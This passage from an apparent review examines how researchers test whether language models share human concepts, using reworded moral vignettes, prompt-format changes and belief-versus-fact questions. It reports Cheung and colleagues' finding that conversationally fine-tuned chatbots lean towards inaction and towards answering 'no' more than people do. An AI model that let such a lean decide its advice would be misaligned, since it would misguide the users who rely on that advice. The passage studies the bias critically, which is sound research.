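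GPT-3's figures support a narrower conclusion. Its feature lists and triplet choices agree as well as the weakest human pair, and both of the low figures involve the direct ratings. Musker and Pavlick found that a GPT-3 model used a seven-point scale badly in questions about mops, and trouble with the scale would produce this pattern even if the model's concepts of tools and reptiles were consistent. The human figures may also somewhat overstate people's consistency. Half the items were tools and half were reptiles, so anyone who reliably distinguishes the two will produce similar distances on every task, regardless of how they compare lizards with crocodiles. When Suresh and colleagues had some models reason step by step, the answers moved closer to people's, but agreement between tasks improved in only some of those models. The experiment is worth repeating on current models, which handle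 rating scales much better.

The choice of models matters for the odd-one-out task too. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compares 77 open models, using 35,000 triplet judgments from each. The models chose which of two things was more similar to a third, while the human data came from people picking the odd one out of three. These two forms of the task are meant to be equivalent, but Suresh and colleagues' results are a reason to check that for each model.

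### Consistency without alignment

Even if a model gives the same answer however a researcher arranges the question, its answer may not depend on the right thing. Huynh (2026) demonstrates this in *Consistency Without Alignment* with a task adapted from a board game. The model sees two lists of ten objects and learns which two, one from each list, form a secret pair, such as a grapefruit and a faucet. It has to help another player find the pair by sending one of six descriptions, ranging from "about the size of a grain of sand" to "about the size of an aircraft carrier".

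A language model's answers need a standard that does not itself come from text, or agreement may only show that two systems learned from similar documents. Huynh therefore draws on data from people. One source is a similarity space called SPoSE, which gives each object a list of 66 numbers fitted to people's odd-one-out choices, so that objects people tend to pair have similar lists. The main result uses something simpler, people's ratings of how large each object is. A description fits an object perfectly if the object's rated size falls within the description's range. Otherwise the fit $f$ declines with the distance $d$ from that range, relative to the range's width $w$:

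$$f = e^{-d/w}$$

The fit for a pair is the lower of its two members' fits. "About the size of a football" fits the grapefruit and faucet perfectly, at 1.00, and "about the size of a chicken egg" fits them less well, at 0.58. But a great many objects are roughly the size of a football, so the egg description narrows down the possibilities more. The probability that a listener settles on the right pair $h$ after description $o$ is

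$$P(h \mid o) = \frac{f(o,h)}{\sum_{h'} f(o,h')}$$

where the sum runs over all 100 possible pairs. Huynh rescales this for each item so that the most informative description scores 1 and the least informative 0.

The chance baseline is a player who ignores the objects and picks a description at random. This player's score for an item is the average score of the six descriptions, and its mean over the 125 items in the main analysis is 0.459. A player who always sends the best-fitting description scores 0.691. A model that scores 0.48 is therefore only slightly above chance.

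Huynh tested seven models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, two of them pretrained only, and scored each in three ways, giving 21 results. To measure consistency, he presented each item with the descriptions in two different orders and counted how often the model chose the same description, minus the rate expected from its overall tendency to choose certain descriptions. All 21 results were consistent by this measure, so the choices depended on the objects. But on informativeness, eight were indistinguishable from random choice and five were worse. The correlation between consistency and distance from chance was only 0.30.

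The evidence supports a narrower claim than the slogan. All six results from the pretrained models are among the eight that were not distinguishable from random, but those models had to work in a chat format they were not trained on. The largest fine-tuned model scored between 0.654 and 0.670, not far below the player who always sends the best fit. With 125 items, the margins of error are about 0.06 either way, so models whose scores are not distinguishable from random may still not be choosing at random. Three other menus, on whether objects are man-made, easy to hold or able to move, did not produce consistent choices. Huynh has also not yet collected any human answers, so nobody knows how people would score. Choosing which description to send is partly a matter of strategy, so a model could have an ordinary grasp of "the size of a football" and still play the game badly.

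The general point still holds, because one clear example is enough to prove it. Stable answers rule out noise, but a model that decided what counts as a mop by the length of the story would also give stable answers. Factor weights would reveal that it was doing this. A comparison with people also needs a baseline score for a respondent who lacks the concept entirely.

### How far people differ about finches

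People's concepts of common nouns, the standard against which models are compared, vary more than one might expect. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 Americans for similarity judgments about animals or politicians. Each person got one target, such as a finch, and judged which of two other animals or politicians was more similar to it, for 36 pairs. They answered every question twice, and 88% of the second answers matched the first, so most people were not guessing.

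However, different people often gave different answers. Marti and colleagues report an average reliability between people of 50%, which they explain as meaning that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. That figure is hard to interpret because it cannot be a simple rate of agreement. The figures for individual words go as low as 33%, but on a question with two options, a random pair of people will agree at least half the time on average, however divided the public is.

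The stronger evidence comes from a statistical model that sorts people into groups with similar answers. The model is weighted toward fewer groups unless the data support more, and it accounts for the 12% of answers that people changed. It produced between 5 and 13 groups for each animal. Marti and colleagues applied a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed, and concluded that at least ten to thirty variants of a common noun's meaning exist in the population. For the animals, the chance that two random people share a variant ranged from 14% to 70%. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", found similar numbers of groups. People were mostly unaware of the differences. They guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody shared.

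Much of the variation that Marti and colleagues found may lie in people's further beliefs about birds, or in what strikes them as similar, rather than in the concept they use to sort birds. Two birdwatchers can pick out exactly the same finches and still disagree about whether finches are smart. People also differ in how they sort things, though mostly in borderline cases. William Labov found in the 1970s that people draw the line between cups and bowls in different places, and that they disagree more about atypical vessels.

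When comparing models with people, it matters which cases they disagree on. A model that calls a wide, shallow cup a bowl may agree with a substantial minority of people, but very few people would agree with one that calls a bundle of plastic bags a good mop. Averaging over participants hides this difference, as does collecting only one answer from each. Marti and colleagues could tell consistent disagreement from carelessness only because they asked everyone twice.

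## Testing with reworded cases

Marti and colleagues asked people the same question twice. Doing this with a language model mostly shows how much its answers vary because of random sampling. It is more informative to describe the same case in different words, and then to describe a different case in nearly the same words.

Psychologists have asked people to rate the sentence "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" as ethical or unethical. "To humiliate an old man from the area, Person X sliced off his beard" is a meaning-preserving rewording, because it describes the same act in mostly different words. Replacing "shame" with "shave" in the original sentence is a meaning-changing edit, because the sentence then describes an ordinary shave instead of an assault, though only one letter differs. A person or model with a stable concept of unethical conduct would condemn the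 act in both descriptions of the humiliation but not the shave.

A test needs both rewordings that should leave the verdict the same and edits that should change it, because a model can get some cases of either kind right without applying the concept. A model that condemned everything would give the same verdict after every rewording, and one that flipped a coin would change its verdict after about half of the edits.

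| | Verdict changes after the edit | Verdict stays after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict stays after rewording** | A stable concept would do this | So would a fixed answer, a keyword or a remembered result |
| **Verdict changes after rewording** | The answers depend on wording, and possibly on meaning too | The answers depend on wording rather than meaning |

A model may give the same verdict after an edit because it doesn't treat the changed feature as relevant, rather than because it missed the change. Similarly, people's ratings of the kidney patient's responsibility hardly changed when he could not have known the risk, but that doesn't mean they failed to read the story.

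### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

Researchers can reword the vignette, the question or the format of the answer.

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | Answer "Yes" or "No" | Answer "No" or "Yes" |
| Labels of the options | Case 1, Case 2 | (A), (B) |
| Direction of the scale | 7 means clearly a mop | 1 means clearly a mop |
| Polarity of the question | Should she report it? | Should she keep quiet about it? |
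| Synonyms | The program harms the environment | The scheme damages the environment |
| Layout | A line break after the instructions | Two vertical bars after the instructions |

Some rewordings change the meaning by accident. A person may think that a foreseen side effect is neither intentional nor unintentional, so asking whether the chairman harmed the environment "unintentionally" is not simply the reverse of asking whether he did so "intentionally". A change in point of view may also alter the case being judged. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models' judgments of moral conflicts were comparatively robust to surface changes but highly sensitive to who was telling the story. That sensitivity can be reasonable, because people who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out whatever makes them look bad. However, the way the model had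 to give its answer changed the most verdicts, and that effect is harder to justify.

#### Labels, positions and random draws

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, measured how prompt format affects models' answers to dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. Each prompt described two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and told the model to name the better one. The researchers tested four open models on 50,000 such pairs in 16 formats. The table shows how often a model's choice differed from its choice in the original format.

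| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels "(A)" and "(B)" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Labels swapped, outcomes in place | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Outcomes swapped, labels in place | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Double bars between the sections | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |
| Instruction phrased as a question | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |
| "Better for you", not "for autonomous driving" | 14% | 11% | 36% | 14% |
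| Added order never to start with "I" | 87% | 6% | 34% | 12% |

A model that chose at random would change its answer half the time, so a rate of 87% must have a systematic cause. When Oh and Demberg combined the instruction never to start with "I" with the labels "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2's rate of changed answers reached 97%. Among its valid answers, it mostly chose "Case 1" in the original format and always chose "(B)" in the new one, so its choices depended little on who died in either format.

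Mistral changed its choice in 78% of pairs when the two outcomes swapped positions, but in only 10% when they kept their positions and swapped labels. These figures fit a preference for a position better than the preference for a label that Oh and Demberg describe. A model that favored the label "Case 1" would have switched to the other outcome when the labels were swapped.

The results for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four models, overstate the effect of rewording, because the temperature was 0.6 and some answers would have changed even if the prompt had not. Four of the changes (double bars, triple hash signs, the question mark and the order about "I") each altered 11% or 12% of its answers, and such different changes would be unlikely to have the same effect by coincidence. If a model picks its preferred option with probability 0.94, two runs of the same prompt will give different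 answers about 11% of the time ($2 \times 0.94 \times 0.06$). The list of formats doesn't include a plain repetition of the original prompt, which would have shown how many answers change through random sampling alone. New labels and swapped positions changed well over 11% of answers, which random sampling is unlikely to explain.

Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of pairs. If its changes had been spread independently across the pairs, that figure would have been about 2%, so some pairs must have been much steadier than others. Oh and Demberg tested this with about 1,000 pairs for each factor, in which the two groups differed only in that factor. They counted a pair as stable if the model made the same choice in the original format and in both label versions of the changed one. Random guessing would fail this test 75% of the time. The model failed it 16%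 of the time when choosing between people and pets, 22% between more and fewer lives, 59% between young and old, and 70% between men and women. It therefore had fairly steady verdicts on the first two questions and almost none on the last. Swapping the labels, so that "Case 2" came before "Case 1", made even the first two unsteady, with failure rates of 54% for people against pets and 73% for more against fewer lives.

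A preference for a label can also make a model appear to weigh a factor that it ignores. Oh and Demberg repeated a 2024 study by Takemoto and found that his program had put the outcome that saves more lives under "Case 1" about three times as often as under "Case 2". A model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to favour saving more lives by 50 percentage points. Subtraction therefore cancels a preference for one answer only if the researcher balances the factors across the options. With balanced pairs, several models no longer showed preferences they had seemed to have.

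The models could follow the instructions. When one option killed people and the other spared them, the models mostly chose correctly, regardless of format. Wording mattered most when the content gave them little reason to prefer either option.

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, concludes from these results that the models' moral reasoning was as sensitive to punctuation as to ethical principles. That is fair for Llama 2 but too strong for Llama 3.1 70B, which kept its preference for saving more lives through nearly every change of layout. More generally, Lin calls on researchers to show parallel-forms reliability, meaning that different versions of a prompt that ask for the same thing produce consistent scores. Psychologists have long required this of questionnaires for people. In the studies Lin reviews, trivial differences in format changed models' accuracy by as much as 76 percentage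 points on some tasks, though that figure is an extreme.

In *Can We Trust Them?*, Delaflor, Delgado Solorzano and Toxtli (2025) tested 24 models on 70 ethical vignettes under varied contexts and framings, using 25,200 queries. They found that larger models were generally more consistent.

One approach is to give models exactly the prompt that people received, as *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* did with ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet. This makes the comparison direct, but if a model tends to choose the first option or the letter "B" and people don't, the researcher may mistake that tendency for a difference in concepts. The study used supplementary checks to address this risk. Averaging over formats is safer where the sample of people allows the same variation.

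### Answering "no" to both questions

The effect of reversing a question's polarity is particularly relevant to case judgments because so many vignettes end with a yes-or-no question. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people's and models' answers to moral dilemmas in four studies, which Dolan (2025) describes in some detail in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first study, 285 people from a representative American sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the fine-tuned Llama 3.1) judged 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good.

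The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Psychologists call this preference omission bias, and people have it too. But "no" is usually the answer that favours inaction, so the first result could have come from a preference for inaction or for the word "no". To separate these explanations, the researchers reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions in a second study with 474 people, and found both preferences in the models.

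Asking about the same choice in opposite wordings can separate a model's support for an action from its lean towards answering "no". Suppose a model answers "no" in 80% of runs when a user asks whether to report a colleague, and in 60% of runs when the user asks whether to keep quiet. It favours reporting in 20% of runs under the first wording and 60% under the second. If the lean towards "no" is equally strong under both, the model's underlying support for reporting is the average, 40%, and the lean lowers the first figure by 20 points and raises the second by 20. A researcher who asked only the first question would estimate the support at 20%, half the underlying figure.

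People's answers shifted somewhat with the wording but far less than the models' did, and people had no systematic lean towards "no". Vanessa Cheung told 404 Media that the models' lean surprised her for that reason. The word "amplified" in the paper's title fits only the omission bias, since people had no systematic lean towards "no" for the models to amplify. According to a 2024 preprint of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, most but not all of the models leaned towards "no". A third study with 491 people found the same two biases in models' answers to everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly.

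The fourth study gives the best evidence about the cause. It compared the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 with two fine-tuned versions, Meta's chatbot and CENTAUR, which other researchers had trained on about 10 million answers from 160 psychology experiments. The chatbot had both biases, and the other two had neither. Fine-tuning for conversation therefore seems to have introduced them, at least in this family of models. Companies train chatbots to be careful, and a careful adviser may often be right to say "no" to a proposal, although the habit becomes a mistake only when the proposal is to do nothing.

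This tendency to answer "no" is a reason not to infer a model's concepts from a single verdict. A model that says the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally might have a narrower concept of intention than most people, or it might just tend to answer "no". Padmanabhan and colleagues had to rule out the same tendency before they could test how their models interpreted "all bears".

### Shame and shave

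*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, by Schröder and colleagues, reports the best-known test using edits that change a case's meaning. They set out to challenge the correlation of 0.95 that Dillion and colleagues had found between a model's moral ratings and people's. Schröder and colleagues argue that a language model learns from sequences of tokens, so it should respond similarly to similar sequences, even when their meanings are very different.

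They took 30 of the scenarios Dillion and colleagues had used, put them into a common format beginning with "Person X", and wrote a second version of each that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. They recruited 400 Americans and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the edited versions on a scale from -4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and CENTAUR rated both sets ten times each. The table gives average ratings for some of the pairs.

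| Original and edit | People, original | People, edited | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame / shave him | -2.94 | 0.48 | -3.90 | -3.82 |
| Sets traps to kill stray cats / rats | -2.78 | 1.24 | -3.96 | -1.59 |
| Campaigns to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | -1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Takes a shortcut / runs on the course to win a marathon | -2.51 | 1.22 | -3.80 | -3.90 |
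| Pays debts before buying things for themselves / food for their children | 2.56 | -0.32 | 3.70 | 3.81 |
| Rescues a kitten from a tree / a tree from a kitten | 3.05 | 0.80 | 3.78 | 3.61 |

The average human rating changed sign in eight of the 30 pairs. GPT-4o-mini's rating never changed sign, and it rated a runner's running on the course as wrong.

The next table summarises the results for all 30 pairs. The second column gives the average size of the change between the two versions, and the third gives the correlation between a respondent's own ratings of them.

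| Respondent | Average change | Original with edited | With people, original | With people, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 | | |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| CENTAUR | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The evidence against the two OpenAI models is stronger than the evidence against Llama and CENTAUR. After correction for the number of comparisons, Llama's and CENTAUR's correlations between original and edited ratings did not differ significantly from people's. But when Schröder and colleagues fitted straight lines to predict the edited ratings from the original ones, they had to use separate lines for people and each of these models. CENTAUR did barely better than the Llama model it was built from, despite its training on human answers. It was also the model with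 no bias towards answering "no" in the study by Cheung and colleagues, so a model can be consistent under one kind of rewording and still miss a change of meaning.

#### How much of the drop is real?

The fall in the correlations needs care, because the edits also changed how far apart the human ratings were. The original acts form two clusters. Every one of them averaged either 2.4 or above, or -1.96 or below. The standard deviation of the human averages was 2.94 for the original acts and only 1.29 for the edited ones, most of which people placed near the middle. The narrower range lowers the correlation by itself. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the human averages and $e$ is that of the model's errors, and the errors are unrelated to the human averages,

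$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

When $s$ is 2.94, a correlation of 0.99 implies errors of about 0.42. When $s$ is 1.29, errors of the same size would give a correlation of 0.95. GPT-4o-mini's correlation was 0.53, so the narrower range explains only a small part of the drop.

The clusters are more of a problem for the original figure of 0.99. A judge who gave one rating to every good act and another to every bad one would also correlate with the human averages at 0.99. The models' near-perfect agreement on the original wording of these 30 items is therefore evidence of little more than an ability to tell good acts from bad ones. If the same judge ignored the edits and gave each edited act its old rating, his correlation with people's new ratings would be 0.52. GPT-4o-mini (0.53) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (0.46) did about as well as this judge, and Llama and CENTAUR did a little better.

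Some of the edited sentences are very odd. One man stops his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens, another person closes the elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and an employee at a morgue removes pepperoni pizza from a dead body. People may have given such sentences middling ratings because they didn't know what to make of them. That would increase the shift in human ratings without reflecting a finer grasp of right and wrong. People did disagree more about the edited acts, with an average standard deviation of 2.23 in their ratings, compared with 1.58 for the original acts. A model may treat "shave" as a typo for "shame", since users often make typos and a useful chatbot overlooks them. Schröder and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling both people and models that surprising words "are not errors". Oddity also can't explain the results for ordinary items, such as killing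 rats or campaigning to free people who were rightly convicted. GPT-4o-mini rated that campaign as highly as a campaign for the innocent.

The prompts also included example scenarios with ratings, which people did not need. Schröder and colleagues included them to follow the procedure of Dillion and colleagues. Such examples may lead a model to copy the rating of the most similar one, which would produce the insensitivity that the study reports. Running the edited items without the examples would show how much the examples affect the results.

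The average change is also a crude measure because it counts a change in the wrong direction as sensitivity. For example, GPT-4o-mini rated giving someone a coat higher in the warm (3.50) than in the cold (3.04). The lower average probably comes from a single stray answer. The ten ratings for the cold version had a standard deviation of 2.47, while most items had less than 0.2. Nine ratings near 4 and one near -4 would produce both that average and that standard deviation.

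The two OpenAI models still fail despite these objections, but the objections affect what we can conclude from the failure. The edits are so drastic that nearly any concept of ethical conduct would lead to a different judgment after them. For example, a marathon runner does nothing wrong by keeping to the course under any moral outlook. A model that fails such an item has most likely misread it, and may still have an ordinary concept of wrongdoing. Subtler edits, such as changing a stranger into a relative, are better for comparing concepts because a competent reader could judge the edited case either way.

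#### Newer models and subtler edits

GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 or earlier, so the shift of 0.42 is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Sauter and Schirmer's altered dilemmas come closer to testing newer models. Replacing "hostages" with "your family" changes the meaning, though how much it should affect the answer is a matter of opinion. Sauter and Schirmer averaged 60 answers to each version, across question forms and option orders, so wording is unlikely to explain the shift towards rule-breaking that they found in nearly all their models. Switching on written reasoning made only a marginal difference. Language models therefore do not always ignore small changes of meaning.

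The shifts were about as large in models that usually kept to the rules as in those that didn't. But newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors, while newer open models from Meta and DeepSeek shifted more. A model might shift less because it follows the rule despite registering the family, or because it barely registers the family. Asking the model who the hostages were would help distinguish these explanations, but a model might recall the detail without using it, as people sometimes do.

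### Remembered vignettes

Suppose a model's training text included the sentence about the elder's beard, along with a report that people condemned the act. By the time the model has processed "cut the beard off of a local elder to", the passage is already familiar and associated with condemnation. One unexpected token at the end may not be enough to overturn that association. The model's judgments would then match people's closely on the original and hardly change on the edited version, as GPT-4o-mini's did, even if the model understood shaving perfectly well.

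Schröder and colleagues suspect something like this, and mention a parallel in research on whether models can work out what other people believe. In a familiar test story, a character can't see what is in a container, and the respondent has to say what the character thinks is inside. Jennifer Hu and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that models overlooked changes to the story, such as a transparent container, which the character can see into. Lin calls such answers recognition-based and lists them as a threat to any psychological test whose items are on the web.

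The evidence for memorisation in the beard case is only circumstantial. Dillion and colleagues looked for signs that their model had memorised the scenarios and found none. The models also still agreed with people when the scenarios were put into a common format, which changed a sentence that began "You see a man lashing his pony" to "Person X lashed his pony". This is further evidence against word-for-word recall. The change kept the meaning, so it served as a test with reworded cases, although nobody reported it as one. It was an easy test, since any judge who could tell good acts from bad would have passed it.

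If a model fails on edited vignettes because it memorized the originals, it should respond normally to edits of unpublished vignettes. If it fails because it gives too little weight to any single word, it should fail on those too. All 30 items came from published studies, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. A second check is to reword the edited case freely. If the model judges "a barber gave an old man a clean shave" acceptable, it understands the act, and something about the published sentence must have caused the error.

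Some prompts encourage a model to repeat a remembered answer. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested two OpenAI models on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Instead of describing the case, the prompt began by telling the model that it knew the trolley problem. GPT-4o said "yes" to pulling the lever in 41.5% of 1,000 runs, and o1-mini in 99.2%. The margin of error on GPT-4o's figure is about 3 percentage points, but it applies only to this one wording of the question.

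*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), a replication, therefore adds variants of the prompt and runs each 100 times. One reverses "Yes" and "No", and another negates the question. Another describes the trolley, the tracks and the six people without naming the problem, because the name could trigger answers a model learned in training, without the model weighing one death against five. Variants that leave out the name are probably the most valuable kind in vignette research, because the best human data are for the famous cases.

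### People are moved by irrelevant content too

People's judgments aren't perfectly consistent, so it would be unfair to hold models to that standard. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared the two by giving 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenes with a choice of two completions. The scenes tested knowledge such as what happens when someone bumps a table or turns around, and the researchers varied details that should have made no difference.

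In one scene, the coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly chose "colder", since the coffee isn't on the stove. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% chose "colder". People were also about twice as likely to think the table would get wet when an empty teapot fell over as when an empty jar did. They judged directions slightly better when a city lay to the north of Ali (64% correct) than when a painting did (58%).

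Inattention does not explain these errors. A second group of 70 people answered some questions twice in one session, and those who got a question wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again. Some defended their wrong answers.

The models erred on many of the same scenes as people. Across types of scene, the scores of Gemma 4 12B, one of Google's open models, correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89. In scenes that differed by only one object, such as coffee or stew, the correlation fell to 0.40, and the model was more sensitive to the object than people were. A shared sensitivity to wording can therefore raise the agreement between people and a model even if they don't share the concept.

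The stew result is open to another interpretation. A figure below 1% is far too low for guessing, so people must have understood the scene in a particular way. Someone who hears that there is stew on the table and that Ali turns on the stove may well infer that he is about to heat the stew, whereas people seldom warm coffee in a pan. On that reading, the object is relevant because it changes what a sensible listener infers. Studdiford and Lupyan grant that their problems have some inherent ambiguity. The same doubt applies to every rewording meant to preserve meaning. Researchers can't settle it by calling a rewording harmless whenever people's verdicts stay the same, because people would then pass the test by definition. A separate group could judge whether the two versions describe the same situation before anyone looks at the verdicts.

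The findings also concern what will happen in a scene, not whether a word applies to it, so they don't show how steady people are when they decide what counts as a cause or a mop. When the polarity of a question changes, Cheung and colleagues' results suggest that people are much steadier than the chatbots of 2024. But when the object in an everyday scene changes, the most capable models were more reliable than people. Overall, people chose correctly in 71% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 90% and GPT-5.2 in 87%. Those two models were also less like people in which questions they got wrong. A current model may therefore differ from people on a reworded case because its judgment follows the meaning of the case and theirs does not.

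## When the model answers a different question: belief and fact

A model can register every detail of a case and still give an odd verdict because it answers a different question from the one the researcher asked. This task confusion can look exactly like a missing concept. In one example, about the word "believe", researchers showed that most of the apparent failure came from the model misreading the task.

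"Believe" suits this purpose because its ordinary use is clear. Whether someone believes a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. A woman who sincerely says "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia" believes it, even though the capital is Canberra.

### A user with a false belief

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested 15 models on KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a large set of questions. In one task the user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is "yes" whether or not X is true, but the models answered "yes" less often when X was false, only 54.4% of the time.

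James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains and then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the figure is a myth. By then the team had tested 24 models, and reasoning models still had trouble. Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the user.

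The preprint also contains evidence against the more serious problem that this result suggests on its own, a concept of belief that requires the belief to be true. Such a concept should fail for other people's beliefs as well, but when the false belief belonged to a third person instead of the user, the models confirmed it about 80.7% of the time. The figure rose to about 92% when the text added that somebody else did not believe it. Mentioning a second person who disagrees makes it clear that the question is about who believes what, and most of the remaining errors disappear.

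The first-person question is also a strange one to ask. Somebody who has just said what she believes has no need to ask whether she believes it, so a listener may look for a more sensible question behind her words, such as whether she is right. People can run the two questions together too. A news summary of the later 24-model study, Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, reported that the models "failed to correct the false belief", although the complaint was that they did not acknowledge it. (One careless summary is an anecdote, of course, and shows little about how people would answer the KaBLE question.)

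### Eighteen ways to state a belief

In August 2026, Nguyen and Salim tested the misreading directly in a follow-up, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They gave ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families 1,000 statements, half true and half false. They put each statement into 18 expressions, such as "I think that X. Do I think that X?", and offered "yes", "no" and "undeterminable" as answers, of which "yes" was always correct.

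The gap is the share of correct answers for true statements minus the share for false ones. It averaged 28 points with "believe", but varied with the wording, from -14.7 points with "seriously doubt" to 49 with "am certain" and 50 with "vaguely remember". The user's stated degree of confidence mattered only at the highest level. When the user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident, the five largest models were right at least 73% of the time about both true and false statements. At 100%, their accuracy on false statements fell by 18 to 48 points, while their accuracy on true ones barely changed.

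The reversal with "seriously doubt" helps to identify the question that the models were answering. If they had answered whether X is true, they would have said "yes" more often to true statements whatever the verb. If they were judging whether the user was right, they would have said "yes" more often to false statements when the user doubted them, because doubting a false statement is correct. On average, the models' answers fit the second pattern. There is no particular reason to expect this pattern from a model with no concept of belief.

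The models' written explanations also support this. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sorted 9,000 of them by the main method used to reach an answer. Its labels matched Nguyen and Salim's on 82.5% of a separate sample of 200. In 42.9% of the explanations, the model being tested checked the facts. On false statements, those answers were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Answers that didn't involve checking the facts were about equally accurate on true and false statements, so nearly all of the accuracy gap between true and false statements came from answers that did.

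One of these, by Gemma 3 12B, responded to a user who supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. The user had asked only about what he supposed, but the response began by describing the question as one about whether the statement was true. It then correctly pointed out that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, and answered "no".

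Nguyen and Salim acknowledge that explanations alone can't establish the cause. Some feature of the prompt, such as an obvious error in the statement, might lead the model to fact-check and separately make "no" more likely.

### Forbidding the fact-check

To test the cause, they added one of three instructions to the end of the prompt. The first told the model that its job was to answer the question about the user's stated belief, not to fact-check. The second permitted fact-checking, and the third required it. The table shows how the first instruction changed the share of correct answers, averaged over the ten models.

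| Expression | True statements, no instruction | True statements, fact-checking forbidden | False statements, no instruction | False statements, fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" | 86.2% | 94.5% | 48.3% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 83.2% | 89.1% | 33.4% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 79.0% | 90.0% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 54.4% | 78.1% | 69.1% | 80.6% |

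Requiring a fact-check instead lowered accuracy on false statements from 48.3% to 37.2% for the four verbs in the first row. The statements and questions stayed the same, so the instruction caused these changes.

For "believe" alone, the ban raised the ten models' average on false statements from about 62% to about 93%, and four models reached 100%. The most striking case is Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which confirmed 94% of true beliefs but only 33% of false ones without the ban, and 96% of false ones with it. A researcher who saw only the results without the ban might well have concluded that the model did not understand believing.

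#### Turning down attention to the claim

Nguyen and Salim also looked inside the models, at attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it computes the next one. Each earlier token $j$ gets a score $s_j$, which determines its weight:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

When the statement was false, all ten models gave its words more weight before wrong answers than before right ones, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of them. Longer statements did not explain the difference.

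More attention to the statement might cause the fact-checking or only accompany it. To find out, they lowered the attention scores of the statement's tokens while the model wrote its answer. Lowering a score by 2 multiplies $e^{s_j}$ by about 0.14, so a statement that had 10% of the total weight would drop to about 1.5%.

This clearly helped one model. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the belief question, averaged over true and false statements, rose from 73.9% to 82.4%. Its accuracy when asked whether the same statements were true fell only from 80.7% to 79.6%, so the intervention had not simply made it answer "yes" to everything. For eight of the other nine models, accuracy on the belief question changed by about a point or less, and for Llama 3.2 3B it fell by 2.4 points. The result shows that attention to the statement contributes to the error in Llama 3.1 8B. The lack of a clear improvement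 in the other models is only weak evidence against task confusion in them, because information from the statement had already spread to the rest of the prompt before the intervention began.

### What the ban did not fix

When fact-checking was forbidden, a gap of about 14 points remained for the four verbs of belief, 8.5 points for "am 80% confident" and 27 points for "vaguely remember". The gap nearly closed for "seriously doubt".

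The remaining gap for "vaguely remember" may be partly conceptual, in a way that doesn't count against the models. If Ann says she vaguely remembers locking the door, but she never locked it, many people would say that she doesn't remember locking it and only thinks she does. Remembering, like knowing, seems to require truth, so "no" is a defensible answer, though Nguyen and Salim count it as an error. This can't explain much of the original 50-point gap, because the gap was almost as large for "am certain", and people can be certain of falsehoods. It better explains why the ban worked less well for remembering than for believing.

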